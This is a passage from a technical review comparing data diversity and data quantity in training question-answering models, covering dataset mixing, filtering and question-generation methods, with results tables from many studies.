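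They then fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 5,000 examples in each run. Training on one form of question raised accuracy by an average of 20.4 points on that form but only 7.6 on the other two. Training on a mixture raised accuracy by an average of 23.7 points across forms and kinds of reasoning, compared with 19.2 points for models trained on a single form or kind and tested on the same one. Because the mixture had fewer examples of each form, it would have done worse than matched training if examples of one form had taught the model nothing about the others.

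This is one of the cleaner fixed-size results, since a single program generated all the questions and computed their answers exactly. But the mixed training data included every question form in the test, so the test was in-distribution for the model trained on it. The questions also differ from ordinary reading comprehension, because each one supplies a set of probabilities and most require a calculation rather than finding the answer in the text.

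Dai and colleagues also tested the effect of shortcuts while keeping the training set the same size. Many causal questions have the same answer as a simpler question about correlation, so a model can get them right without causal reasoning. Accuracy was 1.7 points lower when the training data kept the natural share of such questions than when that share was reduced. A training set can therefore contain all the intended question types and still lead a model to learn a shortcut.

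### When more sources lower the score

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, got a negative result from a large experiment that kept the amount of training data fixed. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 questions with worked solutions from a stronger model. They ranked 27 sources of programming questions by training on each separately, then mixed the top sources in equal shares.

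| Programming sources mixed | Average over all tests | Science tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 43.1 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| 8 | 37.0 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 39.1 |

Training on programming questions from two sources gave a higher average score than training on one, but the average fell with each further doubling of the number of sources. The science scores matter most for robustness, because science differs from the subject of the training data. They also fell, so the extra sources didn't help on a different subject either. Guha and colleagues found a similar pattern when they mixed sources of maths and science questions.

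But they added sources in order of rank, so every step that increased variety also lowered quality. The loss of quality outweighed any benefit from variety, but the experiment doesn't show that variety is harmful when quality is equal. The ranking itself may partly reflect repetition, since they repeated questions from small sources to reach 31,600. A cleaner test would mix sixteen sources that had all scored about the same alone.

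*Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports the same decline in maths and programming, and also recommends one or two good sources. It used the *OpenThoughts* ranking, so it has the same problem. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), long worked solutions were better for fine-tuning than solutions from more diverse fields, but the long ones averaged over 10,000 tokens and the diverse ones about 550. Length and quality, rather than diversity, could explain that result.

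Guha and colleagues' other test of variety is more convincing. They kept the total at 31,600 question-solution pairs and compared one solution per question with sixteen solutions to each of about 2,000 questions. For science questions without exact duplicates, the average score was 35.0 with one solution and 36.2 with sixteen. Using far fewer distinct questions did not lower the average, at least when the solutions varied. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that varied responses help more than varied requests.

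Topic variety was also a weak basis for choosing training data in *s1* (2025), which selected 1,000 examples from a pool of 59,000 to fine-tune a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, and AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems.

| Training data | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 52.0 | 36.7 |
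| 1,000 spread evenly over topics | 54.6 | 26.7 |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 57.6 | 50.0 |
| All 59,000 | 58.1 | 53.3 |

Spreading the training examples evenly over topics raised the GPQA score by 2.6 points, or about five questions, but lowered the AIME score by three problems. Differences this small could be chance. Training on the set chosen by all three criteria gave a much better AIME score, but we can't tell from that result how much variety contributed. Difficulty clearly mattered on GPQA, where training on the 1,000 examples with the longest reasoning gave a score of 59.6.

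### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem and gets a reward if a checker accepts the answer. When a program generates the problems, the supply is unlimited, so any benefit from more varied problems can't be explained by having more of them or repeating them less. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) introduces 400 such programs, called *environments*. For example, one generates Sudoku puzzles and another generates functions to integrate.

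In one study, researchers trained models with the same set-up on 1, 4, 16 or 256 environments, then tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments that none of the models had trained on. Accuracy improved consistently as the number of training environments grew. Models trained on one environment never ran out of new problems, so they can't have done worse for lack of examples. The environments also adjusted their difficulty as the models improved, which reduces the risk that the single-environment models were training on problems that had become too easy. This is strong evidence that variety helps, but the problems were puzzles and maths rather than questions about passages or facts.

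*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) reports a smaller comparison with Qwen3-8B. Spreading 20,000 programming problems over four kinds of task, instead of only one, improved results on maths tests, which were out-of-distribution.

Results on question answering itself are less favourable, and show that a broader source of training questions doesn't always improve answers to unfamiliar ones. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on either maths problems or questions drawn from the web, with a checker for the answers in both cases. Training on the web questions gave higher scores on six of nine tests, including both programming tests and both chat tests. But on GPQA, the science question-answering test, it lowered the model's score from 43.4 to 38.9, while training on maths problems left it at 43.4.

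### When quantity wins

Quantity matters most when the dataset is small. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) generated requests for specialist fields and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on 1,000 to 6,000 of them, and performance was still rising at 6,000. Li and colleagues found that 30,000 examples generally beat 20,000, and 20,000 beat 10,000, though greater diversity narrowed the gaps. In *OpenThoughts*, performance rose steadily from 316 examples to 31,600, and the researchers then built a set of 1.2 million examples.

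More data can also make up for not knowing which examples to choose. In *s1*, training on the full 59,000 examples worked about as well as training on the best 1,000, and on AIME it worked much better than training on a random 1,000. But it took 394 hours of graphics processor time, compared with 7 for 1,000 examples. Someone with plenty of computing power and no good way to judge examples may reasonably use them all.

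The extra examples don't always need new questions. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which trained models to reason about images, kept its sources of questions fixed and increased the number of answers per question from one to eight. The average score rose from 50.5 to 55.2. This change adds variety as well as data, since the eight answers can use different reasoning.

Collecting more data of the same kind makes sense when developers know what users will ask and can get examples of it, or when the only new sources are much worse than the current ones. But it can stop helping, as it did in *DIVE*, where the average score fell from 23.7 to 22.7 when the search-only data doubled from 24,000 to 48,000 examples.

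Whether varied data or more data is the better choice can depend on price, because varied examples usually cost more to collect. If a varied example costs three times as much as a uniform one, the fair comparison is between 10,000 varied examples and 30,000 uniform ones. In *DIVE*, training on 12,000 examples from four fields led to a score 2.9 points higher than training on 48,000 from finance, so the varied set would have been the better purchase even if each example had cost four times as much.

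That calculation may not hold for larger models. The experiments from 2025 and 2026 used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and *DS²-Instruct* found that the gains from its data shrank as models grew.

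## Choosing and mixing existing datasets

The cheapest way to diversify training data is to pool existing datasets. Developers must then decide which datasets to include, how much of each to use, whether to filter the examples, and whether to finish by training on the dataset most like the target. Most of the experiments on these choices for question answering date from 2019 to 2022 and used models that have since been superseded.

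### One pool and twelve unfamiliar datasets

*MRQA 2019 Shared Task* (Fisch, Talmor and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition in which ten teams trained extractive models on the same six datasets, which together contain about 517,000 questions: SQuAD, NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. The organisers then tested the models on twelve other datasets, whose texts included biomedical abstracts, film plots, school exams, children's stories and transcribed lectures. Teams could check their progress on sample questions from six of the twelve, but didn't know what the other six were.

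The table gives average F1 scores for some of the entries and the organisers' own baselines.

| System | Pre-trained model | Six training datasets | Twelve held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Net | XLNet and ERNIE 2.0 | 84.1 | 72.5 |
| Delphi | XLNet | 82.3 | 70.8 |
| Baseline | BERT-Large | 76.3 | 61.8 |
| Baseline | BERT-Base | 74.7 | 58.5 |

All the teams had the same pool, so the choice of datasets can't explain these differences. The choice of pre-trained model seems to explain most of them, and clever uses of the data mattered less. One team trained its model to remove information about which dataset a question came from, hoping it would learn only what the datasets had in common. This added 1.9 points with BERT-Base but only 0.4 with BERT-Large.

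The competition had no entry trained on a single dataset, so it can't show how much mixing helped. But the organisers did check whether a shortage of similar training data caused the low scores, in which case a few examples from the target dataset should fix most of the problem. They fine-tuned the BERT-Large baseline separately for six of the held-out datasets, using between 674 and 2,948 questions from each. The average score rose by 4.6 points, but the model caught up with D-Net on only one dataset, whose questions came from templates. On the other five, switching to a better pre-trained model raised scores more than fine-tuning on a small sample of the target data.

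### Which datasets to include

Longpre, Lu and colleagues (2019), the Apple team behind Delphi, ran the missing comparison in *An Exploration of Data Augmentation and Sampling Techniques for Domain-Agnostic Question Answering*. They trained BERT-Base on each of the six datasets separately and on all six together, then fine-tuned a copy of the six-dataset model on each dataset again.

The models that started from the mixture had higher exact-match scores almost everywhere, including on datasets outside the pool. Specialising afterwards did little damage to what they had learned from the mixture. (The mixture was also several times larger than any single dataset, so variety may deserve only part of the credit.)

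Of the models trained on one dataset, the SQuAD model had the best average both inside and outside the pool. The TriviaQA and SearchQA models did poorly on nearly everything except their own data. Štefánik and colleagues found that training on either also makes a model rely more on shortcuts. Talmor and Berant's ranking was almost the reverse, probably because they tested on different targets. Two of their five targets use web snippets, as TriviaQA and SearchQA do, while none of Longpre and colleagues' six development datasets does. A ranking of training datasets is therefore useful only to the extent that its test sets resemble the intended use.

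A dataset's name is only a crude guide to its contents. Lyu, Foster and Graham (2022), in *Extending the Scope of Out-of-Domain*, divided the questions in SQuAD and NewsQA into five types: people, places, numbers, descriptions and other things. They trained BERT-Base on 500 to 8,000 questions of a single type and tested it on all five. The models learned to answer each type mainly from examples of that type. For instance, adding questions about people or places did little to help the models answer questions about numbers, even though the passages came from the same source.

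An answer type that is missing from the training data probably matters much more than one that is somewhat under-represented. This may be why Miller and colleagues found that answer types explain little of the performance loss on Reddit and Amazon. SQuAD contains thousands of questions of every type, and its mix differs only modestly from the mix in those two datasets.

Lyu and colleagues also split the data by length and by the position of the answer in the passage. Question and passage length made no clear difference once there were enough examples, but answer length mattered. A model trained on SQuAD's longer answers returned 6.4 words on average, compared with 2.8 for one trained on the shorter answers, and each did badly on the other's questions. Models trained on answers near the start of the passage also did worse on answers near the end, and vice versa. Comparing two datasets' answer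 lengths and positions takes a few lines of code and is worth doing before pooling them.

### How much of each dataset

Suppose a developer wants to combine MCTest, which has about 1,400 training questions, with the 130,000 in SQuAD 2.0. If the developer samples in proportion to size, MCTest supplies about 1% of the training examples and may have almost no influence. If each dataset supplies half, each MCTest question appears about 93 times as often as each SQuAD question, and the model may memorise the MCTest questions. A common compromise is to make each dataset's share proportional to the square root of its size, which here gives MCTest about 9%. Another is to cap how much the large datasets contribute.

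The unit used to count training data also matters. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so developers split long passages into overlapping segments, and each segment becomes a training item. The table uses counts from Longpre and colleagues to show how this affects the MRQA pool.

| Dataset | Questions | Share of questions | Segments | Share of segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 87,000 | 17% | 87,000 | 6% |
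| HotpotQA | 73,000 | 14% | 73,000 | 5% |
| NewsQA | 74,000 | 14% | 214,000 | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 104,000 | 20% | 189,000 | 12% |
| TriviaQA | 62,000 | 12% | 337,000 | 22% |
| SearchQA | 117,000 | 23% | 657,000 | 42% |

TriviaQA and SearchQA supply about a third of the questions but nearly two thirds of the segments. Training BERT on either one had also transferred least well to the other datasets. The team therefore capped SearchQA at 100,000 questions and the rest at 120,000, and used one occurrence of each answer instead of up to ten. Using less of SearchQA improved F1 slightly.

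Another MRQA team found that shuffling questions from all six datasets together worked better than training on the datasets one after another.

Even with sensible proportions, adding more sources can dilute good data with bad, as probably happened in *OpenThoughts*.

### Whether to filter

Removing examples because they look useless is riskier than removing wrong answers, which is usually sensible. Nearly half of the segments in the MRQA pool don't contain the answer, and developers usually discarded them before training. But a model in use has to search every segment and return its most confident answer. For example, a long review might mention the age of the old kettle in one segment, along with several other periods of time, and a delivery time in another. A model trained only on segments that contain the answer may be very confident about the delivery time, because it is the only candidate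 in its segment.

Longpre and colleagues kept these segments and trained the model to abstain on them, which was their most useful change to the data. With XLNet-Base, average F1 on six datasets outside the pool rose from 59.6 to 61.2, and with shorter segments of 200 tokens it rose from 52.1 to 59.7.

*Generalized but not Robust?* (Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of modifying training data, including adding datasets, generating extra examples and filtering. More data, whether from other datasets or generated, generally improved performance on both unfamiliar and deliberately misleading inputs. Filtering, which earlier work had found helpful for inference tasks, lowered out-of-distribution accuracy on question answering. Such filters typically remove examples that are easy for a simple model, on the theory that they teach shortcuts. But many easy questions are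 just ordinary ones, and removing them leaves a smaller and possibly narrower dataset.

### How much the pool helped on Reddit and Amazon

Scores on the twelve MRQA datasets reflect changes in text, question style and reasoning all at once. The SQuAD-style tests on Reddit posts and Amazon reviews change little except the text. The table pairs three models entered in MRQA with models trained on SQuAD alone, using F1 scores from Miller and colleagues.

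| Model | Training data | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (XLNet) | Six datasets | 94.7 | 88.0 | 87.7 |
| XLNet-123 | SQuAD | 94.9 | 84.9 | 85.7 |
| BERT-cased-whole-word | Six datasets | 93.4 | 84.0 | 82.9 |
| Tuned BERT-1seq Large | SQuAD | 93.3 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| BERT-Large with adversarial training | Six datasets | 88.6 | 76.8 | 76.0 |
| BERT-Large Baseline | SQuAD | 92.7 | 81.2 | 80.8 |

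Delphi did better than any SQuAD-only model on both new test sets and was clearly above the trend line. It scored 3.1 points higher on Reddit and 2.0 points higher on Amazon than XLNet-123, which had about the same SQuAD score. The second pair of models differs by 1.8 points on Reddit and by 0.4 on Amazon, where the difference is within the margin of error.

In the third pair, the model trained on six datasets did worse than the SQuAD-only model on all three tests. It scored 4.1 points lower on SQuAD, which, given the Amazon trend's slope of 1.36, predicts a gap of about 5.6 points on Amazon. The actual gap was 4.8, so the five extra datasets improved the model's Amazon score by less than a point relative to the trend. The SQuAD-only model would still have been the better choice for answering questions about product reviews.

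It isn't clear why Delphi gained so much more. It combined a stronger pre-trained model with the no-answer segments and the cap on SearchQA, and the comparison can't separate them. Even its lead on Amazon may owe little to the extra datasets, since a variant of XLNet-123 that had also trained on SQuAD's development questions scored 87.2 there. (On Reddit, that variant scored only 84.8.)

Delphi's developers also tried to add variety by paraphrasing questions and passages, translating them into German and back. All twelve settings they report for XLNet-Large lowered the average score on datasets outside the pool, from 68.1 F1 to between 65.6 and 67.5. They suspected that a large pre-trained model already handles such rewording, and that the pool was varied enough to make paraphrases redundant.

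### From eight datasets to twenty

The MRQA pool contained only extractive questions. In *UNIFIEDQA*, Khashabi, Min and colleagues (2020) mixed four formats: extractive, multiple-choice, yes/no, and questions that the model answers in its own words. They wrote every question and answer as plain text so that one T5 model could learn from all of them. They drew equally from eight datasets, regardless of size. The model did about as well as eight models that each specialised in one dataset, and it generalised well to twelve datasets it hadn't trained on.

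*UNIFIEDQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) then increased the number of training datasets to twenty. The table gives both versions' average scores on datasets that neither was trained on, and the gain on datasets that both were trained on.

| T5 size | 8 datasets, unfamiliar | 20 datasets, unfamiliar | Gain, unfamiliar | Gain, familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 41.7 | 43.4 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
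| Base | 51.9 | 55.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Large | 58.2 | 62.7 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 3 billion parameters | 66.1 | 69.9 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
| 11 billion parameters | 70.6 | 73.7 | 3.0 | 0.8 |

The gains on unfamiliar datasets were larger at every model size, and largest for the middle-sized model. They were also uneven across datasets. The biggest model improved from 49.6 to 76.1 on ReCoRD, a set of questions about news articles, which accounts for over a third of that model's average gain. The model's median gain was only 1.1 points. Version 2 added NewsQA to the training data, so much of the improvement on ReCoRD may come from training on more news.

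Besides being more varied, the second version's pool was roughly twice as large, with at least 760,000 questions compared with about 390,000, going by the dataset sizes in the first paper. The second version also trained for 250,000 steps instead of 100,000. If it kept the equal shares, each of the original datasets got the same amount of training as before (100,000/8 = 250,000/20 = 12,500 steps' worth), and the new datasets came on top. The experiment therefore shows the effect of adding datasets without training less on the original ones. It doesn't show whether twenty datasets would beat eight on a fixed training budget.

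### Systems that search need two kinds of data

In a retrieval-based system, the best training data for the reader, which extracts the answer, may be poor for the retriever, which finds the passages. Many SQuAD questions make sense only beside the paragraph their writers were looking at. Similarly, "How long did the old kettle last?" works for a reader that already has the review, but is nearly useless for teaching a retriever to pick that review out of ten thousand others about kettles. Questions that people wrote before anyone had found a passage, such as the Google searches in Natural Questions, are closer to what a retriever receives in use.

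In *To Adapt or to Annotate*, Dua, Strubell and colleagues (2023) tested whole question-answering systems on five unfamiliar domains and found that the systems often answered poorly even when retrieval was good. They also found that the way a new domain differs from the original training data helps predict which kind of extra training data will work.

It is therefore useful to measure the two parts separately. Suppose the retriever finds the right passage for 80% of questions, and the reader answers 50% of those correctly, so the system answers 40% of all questions correctly. Raising the retriever's figure to 90% would bring the total to 45%, while raising the reader's to 60% would bring it to 48%. In that case, the developers should first look for better training data for the reader.

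### Choosing a mixture

If the target is known:

1. Collect a few hundred real questions from it, or more if possible, and set half aside as a final test.
2. Train a small model on the same number of examples from each candidate dataset, and score each model on the other half.
3. Train on a mixture of the better datasets and compare it with the best single one. Count segments or tokens, not just questions, when setting the shares.
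4. Fine-tune the winner on whatever target examples are left for training. If this helps a lot, collect more of them. If it barely helps, try a stronger pre-trained model before looking for more datasets.

The third step may not be worth much effort if you have plenty of target examples, because the starting point hardly mattered after fine-tuning in Talmor and Berant's experiments.

If the target is unknown, the developers need stand-ins for it:

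1. Hold out several whole datasets that differ from one another in text, question style and answer length. Use some to make decisions and keep the rest hidden until the end, as the MRQA organisers did.
2. Start with every dataset whose answers are mostly correct, and cap the largest.
3. Remove one dataset at a time and retrain. Leave it out only if the average on the stand-ins improves and no single score falls badly.
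4. Skip the final specialisation, unless one kind of question turns out to dominate once the system is in use.

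## Generating varied questions for training

Pooling datasets only helps with the kinds of text and questions that someone has already collected. A kitchen shop, for example, may have thousands of reviews but no questions about them. It could pay people to write questions, but having a model write them is much cheaper. However, the model may write the same few kinds of question thousands of times.

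### The pipeline

Take the invented review that begins "My old kettle lasted nine years." A pipeline that turns such passages into extractive training data usually has five steps:

1. Choose a passage. This is where new vocabulary, topics and writing styles come in.
2. Choose an answer from it. "Nine years" is an obvious choice. If the pipeline only ever picks periods of time, nearly every question will begin "How long".
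3. Generate a question with that answer. "How long did the old kettle last?" fits "nine years", and so does "What was the lifespan of the kettle that this one replaced?" The method of choosing words determines how often the generator writes the less obvious one.
4. Check the pair, and discard or correct it if the answer is wrong. This step can remove variety along with errors.
5. Train the question-answering model on the result, with or without human-written questions.

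(Some generators write the question and answer together, which merges steps 2 and 3.)

### Beam search and nucleus sampling

A generator writes one word at a time, giving every possible next word a probability. Suppose that for the answer "nine years" the probabilities for the first word are:

| How | What | For | After | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

*Beam search* looks for the most probable whole question. With a beam size of 2, it keeps the two most probable partial questions at each step, which here start as "How" (0.5) and "What" (0.3). If "long" follows "How" with probability 0.6 and "was" follows "What" with probability 0.9, "How long" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and "What was" has 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. If "did" then follows "How long" with probability 0.7 and "the" follows "What was" with probability 0.9, the totals become 0.21 and 0.243,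 so "What was the" is now more probable. Beam search can therefore choose a question whose first word was not the most probable. But it always gives the same question for the same passage and answer, and in this example it drops questions beginning "For" or "After" at the first step.

*Nucleus sampling* picks the next word at random from the nucleus, the smallest set of most probable words whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. At *p* = 0.75, the nucleus is "How" and "What", whose probabilities add up to 0.80, so the generator picks "How" with probability 0.50/0.80 = 0.625. At *p* = 0.95, the nucleus also includes "For" and "After", leaving out only "Why". At *p* = 0.1, the nucleus is just "How", so the generator always picks the most probable word.

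### Does sampling produce better training data?

In *On the Importance of Diversity in Question Generation for QA*, Sultan, Chandel and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models of two sizes to write questions, using between 5% and 100% of about 76,000 SQuAD examples. Each generator wrote one question for every passage and answer in a separate part of SQuAD. They then trained a BERT model on the generated questions alone. The comparison holds the passages, the answers and the number of questions fixed.

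The table gives the BERT model's F1 on SQuAD test questions when the larger generator wrote its training data.

| Generator's share of training data | Beam search | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 83.2 | 82.7 | 83.1 | 83.1 |
| 20% | 83.9 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| 50% | 84.3 | 84.8 | 85.3 | 85.7 |
| 100% | 84.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 86.1 |

With all the training data, nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95 beat beam search by 1.6 points. Sampling at *p* = 0.1, which is almost deterministic, gave a quarter of that lead, so variety probably accounts for somewhat less than the full 1.6 points. With 5% of the data, the lead disappeared (the smaller generator kept half a point), presumably because a poorly trained generator's less likely words are more often wrong.

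Human-written questions for the same passages gave a score of 86.3, barely more than the best generated questions. Increasing the number of questions per answer from one to five raised the score only from 86.1 to 86.4, a smaller gain than a better way of choosing words produced.

The generators trained on SQuAD also produced questions for NewsQA's articles. With the larger generator and all its training data, the answering model scored 60.6 F1 on NewsQA when trained on questions from beam search, 63.8 with nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.95, and 67.9 with human-written questions. The generator had not trained on NewsQA, but the answering model had trained on its passages, with answers that people had picked out. The result is therefore relevant when text from the new source is available but questions about it are not, as with a shop that has only reviews. It is weak evidence of how a model would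 handle text from a source that nobody has collected.

### Why similarity to human questions is a poor guide

Training a model on every candidate dataset is slow, so researchers often judge a question generator by scores such as ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases its questions share with human-written ones. For all eight of Sultan and colleagues' generators, beam search scored best and sampling with *p* = 0.95 scored worst. This is almost the reverse of the methods' ranking by usefulness for training.

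A generated question is usually scored against only one human question. For example, one passage describes how Nikola Tesla appeared on the cover of *Time* on his 75th birthday. If the human question asks who was on the cover, a generated question about which scientist received letters from over 70 colleagues gets a low score, although its answer is also Tesla. This scoring penalises a generator for producing varied questions, because a varied set has to depart from the single reference.

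Sultan and colleagues propose a measure that rewards both accuracy and variety:

score = *w* × P(GT) + (1 − *w*) × P(GT in N)

GT ("ground truth") is the next word of the human question, and N is the nucleus. P(GT) is the average probability of picking that word when sampling from the nucleus. P(GT in N) is the share of steps at which the nucleus contains the word. The weight *w* sets the balance between them.

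With the probabilities above and *w* = 0.7, if the human question begins with "How", a generator with *p* = 0.75 scores 0.7 × 0.625 + 0.3 = 0.74 on that word, and one with *p* = 0.95 scores 0.66. If the question begins with "For", the first generator scores 0 because "For" is outside its nucleus, while the second scores 0.7 × 0.104 + 0.3 = 0.37. The wider nucleus lowers the score slightly on obvious questions but raises it by more on unusual ones.

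The median rank correlation between this score and the trained model's F1 was above 0.9 on both datasets, while the best existing measure did poorly and sometimes correlated negatively. The researchers chose *w* separately for each dataset (0.7 for SQuAD and 0.8 for NewsQA), though they report that a wide range of values worked. The measure also requires the generator's word probabilities, so it can't be used to assess a finished set of questions from an unknown source.

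### Varying the answers too

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2020), in *Improving the Robustness of QA Models to Challenge Sets*, built a generator that varies steps 2 and 3 separately. It draws one set of random numbers before choosing an answer and another before writing the question, so new numbers should give a new answer or question. Generators of this type (*variational* models) often learn to ignore the random numbers and produce nearly the same output every time. To prevent this, the training objective includes a penalty for each set:

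penalty = |*D* − *C*|

*D* is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here reflects how much information the random numbers carry about the answer or question, and *C* is a target that the researchers choose. They had the generator pick 50 answers from each SQuAD test passage. It found about 3,100 different answers in total with *C* = 0, about 71,200 with *C* = 5, and about 103,300 with *C* = 20. The share of human-chosen answers that it found exactly rose from 16% to 61%, then fell to 42%. With *C* = 20, many of the extra answers were phrases that nobody would ask about.

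They combined questions from three settings, trained BERT on them, then fine-tuned it on SQuAD. They tested it on twelve challenge sets, including other datasets, reworded questions, misleading passages and typing errors. The table compares this with three earlier generators. The averages are computed from the F1 scores for each set, and the last column leaves out a set with only 56 questions.

| Generated data added to SQuAD | Generated pairs | Average of 12 sets | Average of 11 sets |
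|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 65.4 | 66.8 |
| HarQG | 1,205,000 | 65.9 | 66.8 |
| SemQG | 1,204,000 | 67.1 | 68.5 |
| InfoHCVAE (also variational) | 824,000 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| Shinoda and colleagues' generator | 432,000 | 67.5 | 68.2 |

Their generator used the least data and did not lower the score on any of the twelve sets, while HarQG's 1.2 million pairs added almost nothing. This is decent evidence against relying on quantity, but weaker evidence for variety of question type, because InfoHCVAE had the best average even though 77% of its questions contained "what", compared with 58% in SQuAD. InfoHCVAE also had almost twice as many pairs.

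Shinoda and colleagues used their generator to produce more varied questions, all about SQuAD's own Wikipedia passages. Training on these questions did not improve the model's score on NewsQA, which covers news articles. The score stayed at 49.2, compared with 62.9 when the model was trained on NewsQA's own questions.

### Forcing rare kinds of question

Random sampling still favours whatever is common in the generator's training data. *CliniQG4QA* (Yue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead gives the generator the opening words of each question. The goal was to answer questions about hospital notes from one collection, MIMIC-III, using a generator trained on questions about another, emrQA. For each piece of text, a separate model predicts several two-word openings that a person might use, such as "What treatment" or "How often", and the generator completes a question from each one.

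Beam search produced three versions of "Does the patient have any pain?" from a note listing a dose of acetaminophen for pain. The new method also produced questions about why the patient had the drug and how the pain was treated. With the basic generator, beam search produced no "why" questions, and only forcing the opening words produced any "when" questions.

The researchers kept the generated datasets about as large as emrQA. The table shows exact match on MIMIC-III for DocReader, an extractive model, with one of the three generators they tried.

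| Training data | All 1,287 questions | 312 human-written questions |
|---|---|---|
| emrQA | 63.5 | 69.9 |
| Generated, likeliest word each time | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| Generated, beam search (three per text) | 69.1 | 72.1 |
| Generated, nucleus sampling | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Generated, forced openings | 71.1 | 74.7 |

The 312 human-written questions are a fairer test than the other 975, which the generators wrote and experts then checked. On the human-written questions, forced openings led to only about four more correct answers than nucleus sampling. Most of the gain over the plainest generator came from having any variety at all.

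A larger comparison shows a clearer advantage for explicit instructions. Yadav, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit over Implict*, generated five question-answer pairs for each SQuAD passage and measured how many words the pairs shared. The average overlap was 57% with nucleus sampling, only slightly below the 63% without sampling. Telling the generator which fifth of the passage to use, which question word to use, or which name or number to ask about reduced it to 31–36%. They suspect that the generators copy the habits of SQuAD's question writers, who took 71% of their questions from the first half of the passage.

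They then trained BERT on 10,570 generated pairs from each method. The exact-match scores on SQuAD were:

| Method | BART as generator | LLaMA 7B as generator |
|---|---|---|
| Nucleus sampling | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Specified question word | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| Specified part of passage | 69.6 | 72.7 |
| Specified name or number | 69.3 | 72.6 |
| Best combination | 71.8 | 73.3 |

The same number of human-written pairs gave 74.1. Explicit instructions added 7.3 points with BART, a small older model, but only 1.4 with LLaMA 7B, which wrote better questions even without them.

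The differences were larger on SubjQA, a set of questions about customer reviews, where each product category had only about 100 training pairs. Averaged over five categories, exact match was 11.3 with nucleus sampling, 11.6 with human-written pairs and 22.5 with specified names or numbers. But the nucleus sampling average includes a zero on restaurant reviews, and specifying the question word led to a zero on groceries, so training on so few examples is evidently erratic.

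### Wrong answers and overzealous filters

Unusual questions are more likely to be wrong. When people checked a sample from Shinoda and colleagues' generator at its most varied setting, they judged 30.5% of the answers incorrect, compared with 7.5% in SQuAD itself. The data still helped, perhaps because the model finished its training on human-written questions. (Sen and Saffari's corrupted answers also did little damage on SQuAD, but much more on TriviaQA.)

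The usual way to remove faulty question-answer pairs from generated data is a *round-trip* filter. A question-answering model answers each question, and the pipeline keeps the pair only if the model's answer matches the original. This removes many errors, but it also removes valid questions that the model can't answer, which are often the ones worth training on.

Suppose a generator writes 800 ordinary questions, 760 of them valid, and 200 unusual ones, 140 of them valid. A filter keeps only the questions that a model answers correctly, and the model correctly answers 95% of the valid ordinary questions and half of the valid unusual ones. The filter therefore keeps 722 valid ordinary questions and 70 valid unusual ones, and the unusual share of the valid questions falls from 16% to 9%. The filtered dataset has fewer invalid questions, but it has also lost half of the valid unusual questions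 that made it more varied.

In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) wanted difficult questions, so they trained their generator on AdversarialQA, whose questions people had written to fool a model. Round-trip filtering threw out many hard but valid questions, so they used other trained models to relabel questions with new answers instead of discarding every question where the answers disagreed.

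Training on the resulting data reduced how often people trying to fool the question-answering model succeeded, from 17.6% to 8.8%. Scores also improved on nine of twelve datasets from the MRQA competition. The first result is some of the more convincing evidence for generated questions, because people wrote new questions to fool the finished model. But the generated data added many examples as well as new kinds of difficulty, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The choice between beam search and sampling made little difference here, unlike in Sultan and colleagues' experiments. It may matter less when the generator has already learned from unusual questions.

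### Getting varied sets from large language models

Developers now usually ask a large language model to write the questions. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) uses a typical prompt, which requests questions about a research paper that range "from misled to profound" and from conceptual to detailed. Asking for variety this way helps less than one might expect.

*Self-Study Reconsidered* (Alimaskina, Shveykin et al., 2026) traced generated questions back to the document passages they were about. The questions covered new text quickly at first, then kept returning to the same passages. Five kinds of prompt, including ones for summaries and creative tasks, often led to the same passages. Headings, tables, numbers and junk text all attracted questions. Labeling a paragraph as important with a banner above it raised the share of questions about that paragraph from 25% to 36%.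 If the documents were product reviews, many of the questions could easily be about star ratings and leftover web code.

To measure how often generated questions focused on irrelevant text, researchers scattered a piece of meaningless web markup through three document collections. In a collection of research papers, 62% of the questions were about the markup. Asking for four different questions at once reduced this to 43%, and assigning each question a particular sentence reduced it to 18%. But assigning sentences may cause the generator to miss questions that connect distant parts of a document, such as one comparing an old kettle with a new one described in a different section.

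Raising the randomness of word choice doesn't solve the problem of repetitive questions. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) points out that it changes the words but not the ideas expressed, and that a model generating questions in separate batches has no access to the earlier ones. *S³-R1* (2026) deals with repetition more directly by showing the generator an existing question, prompting it to write a different one, filtering out close copies and changing the examples in the prompt each time.

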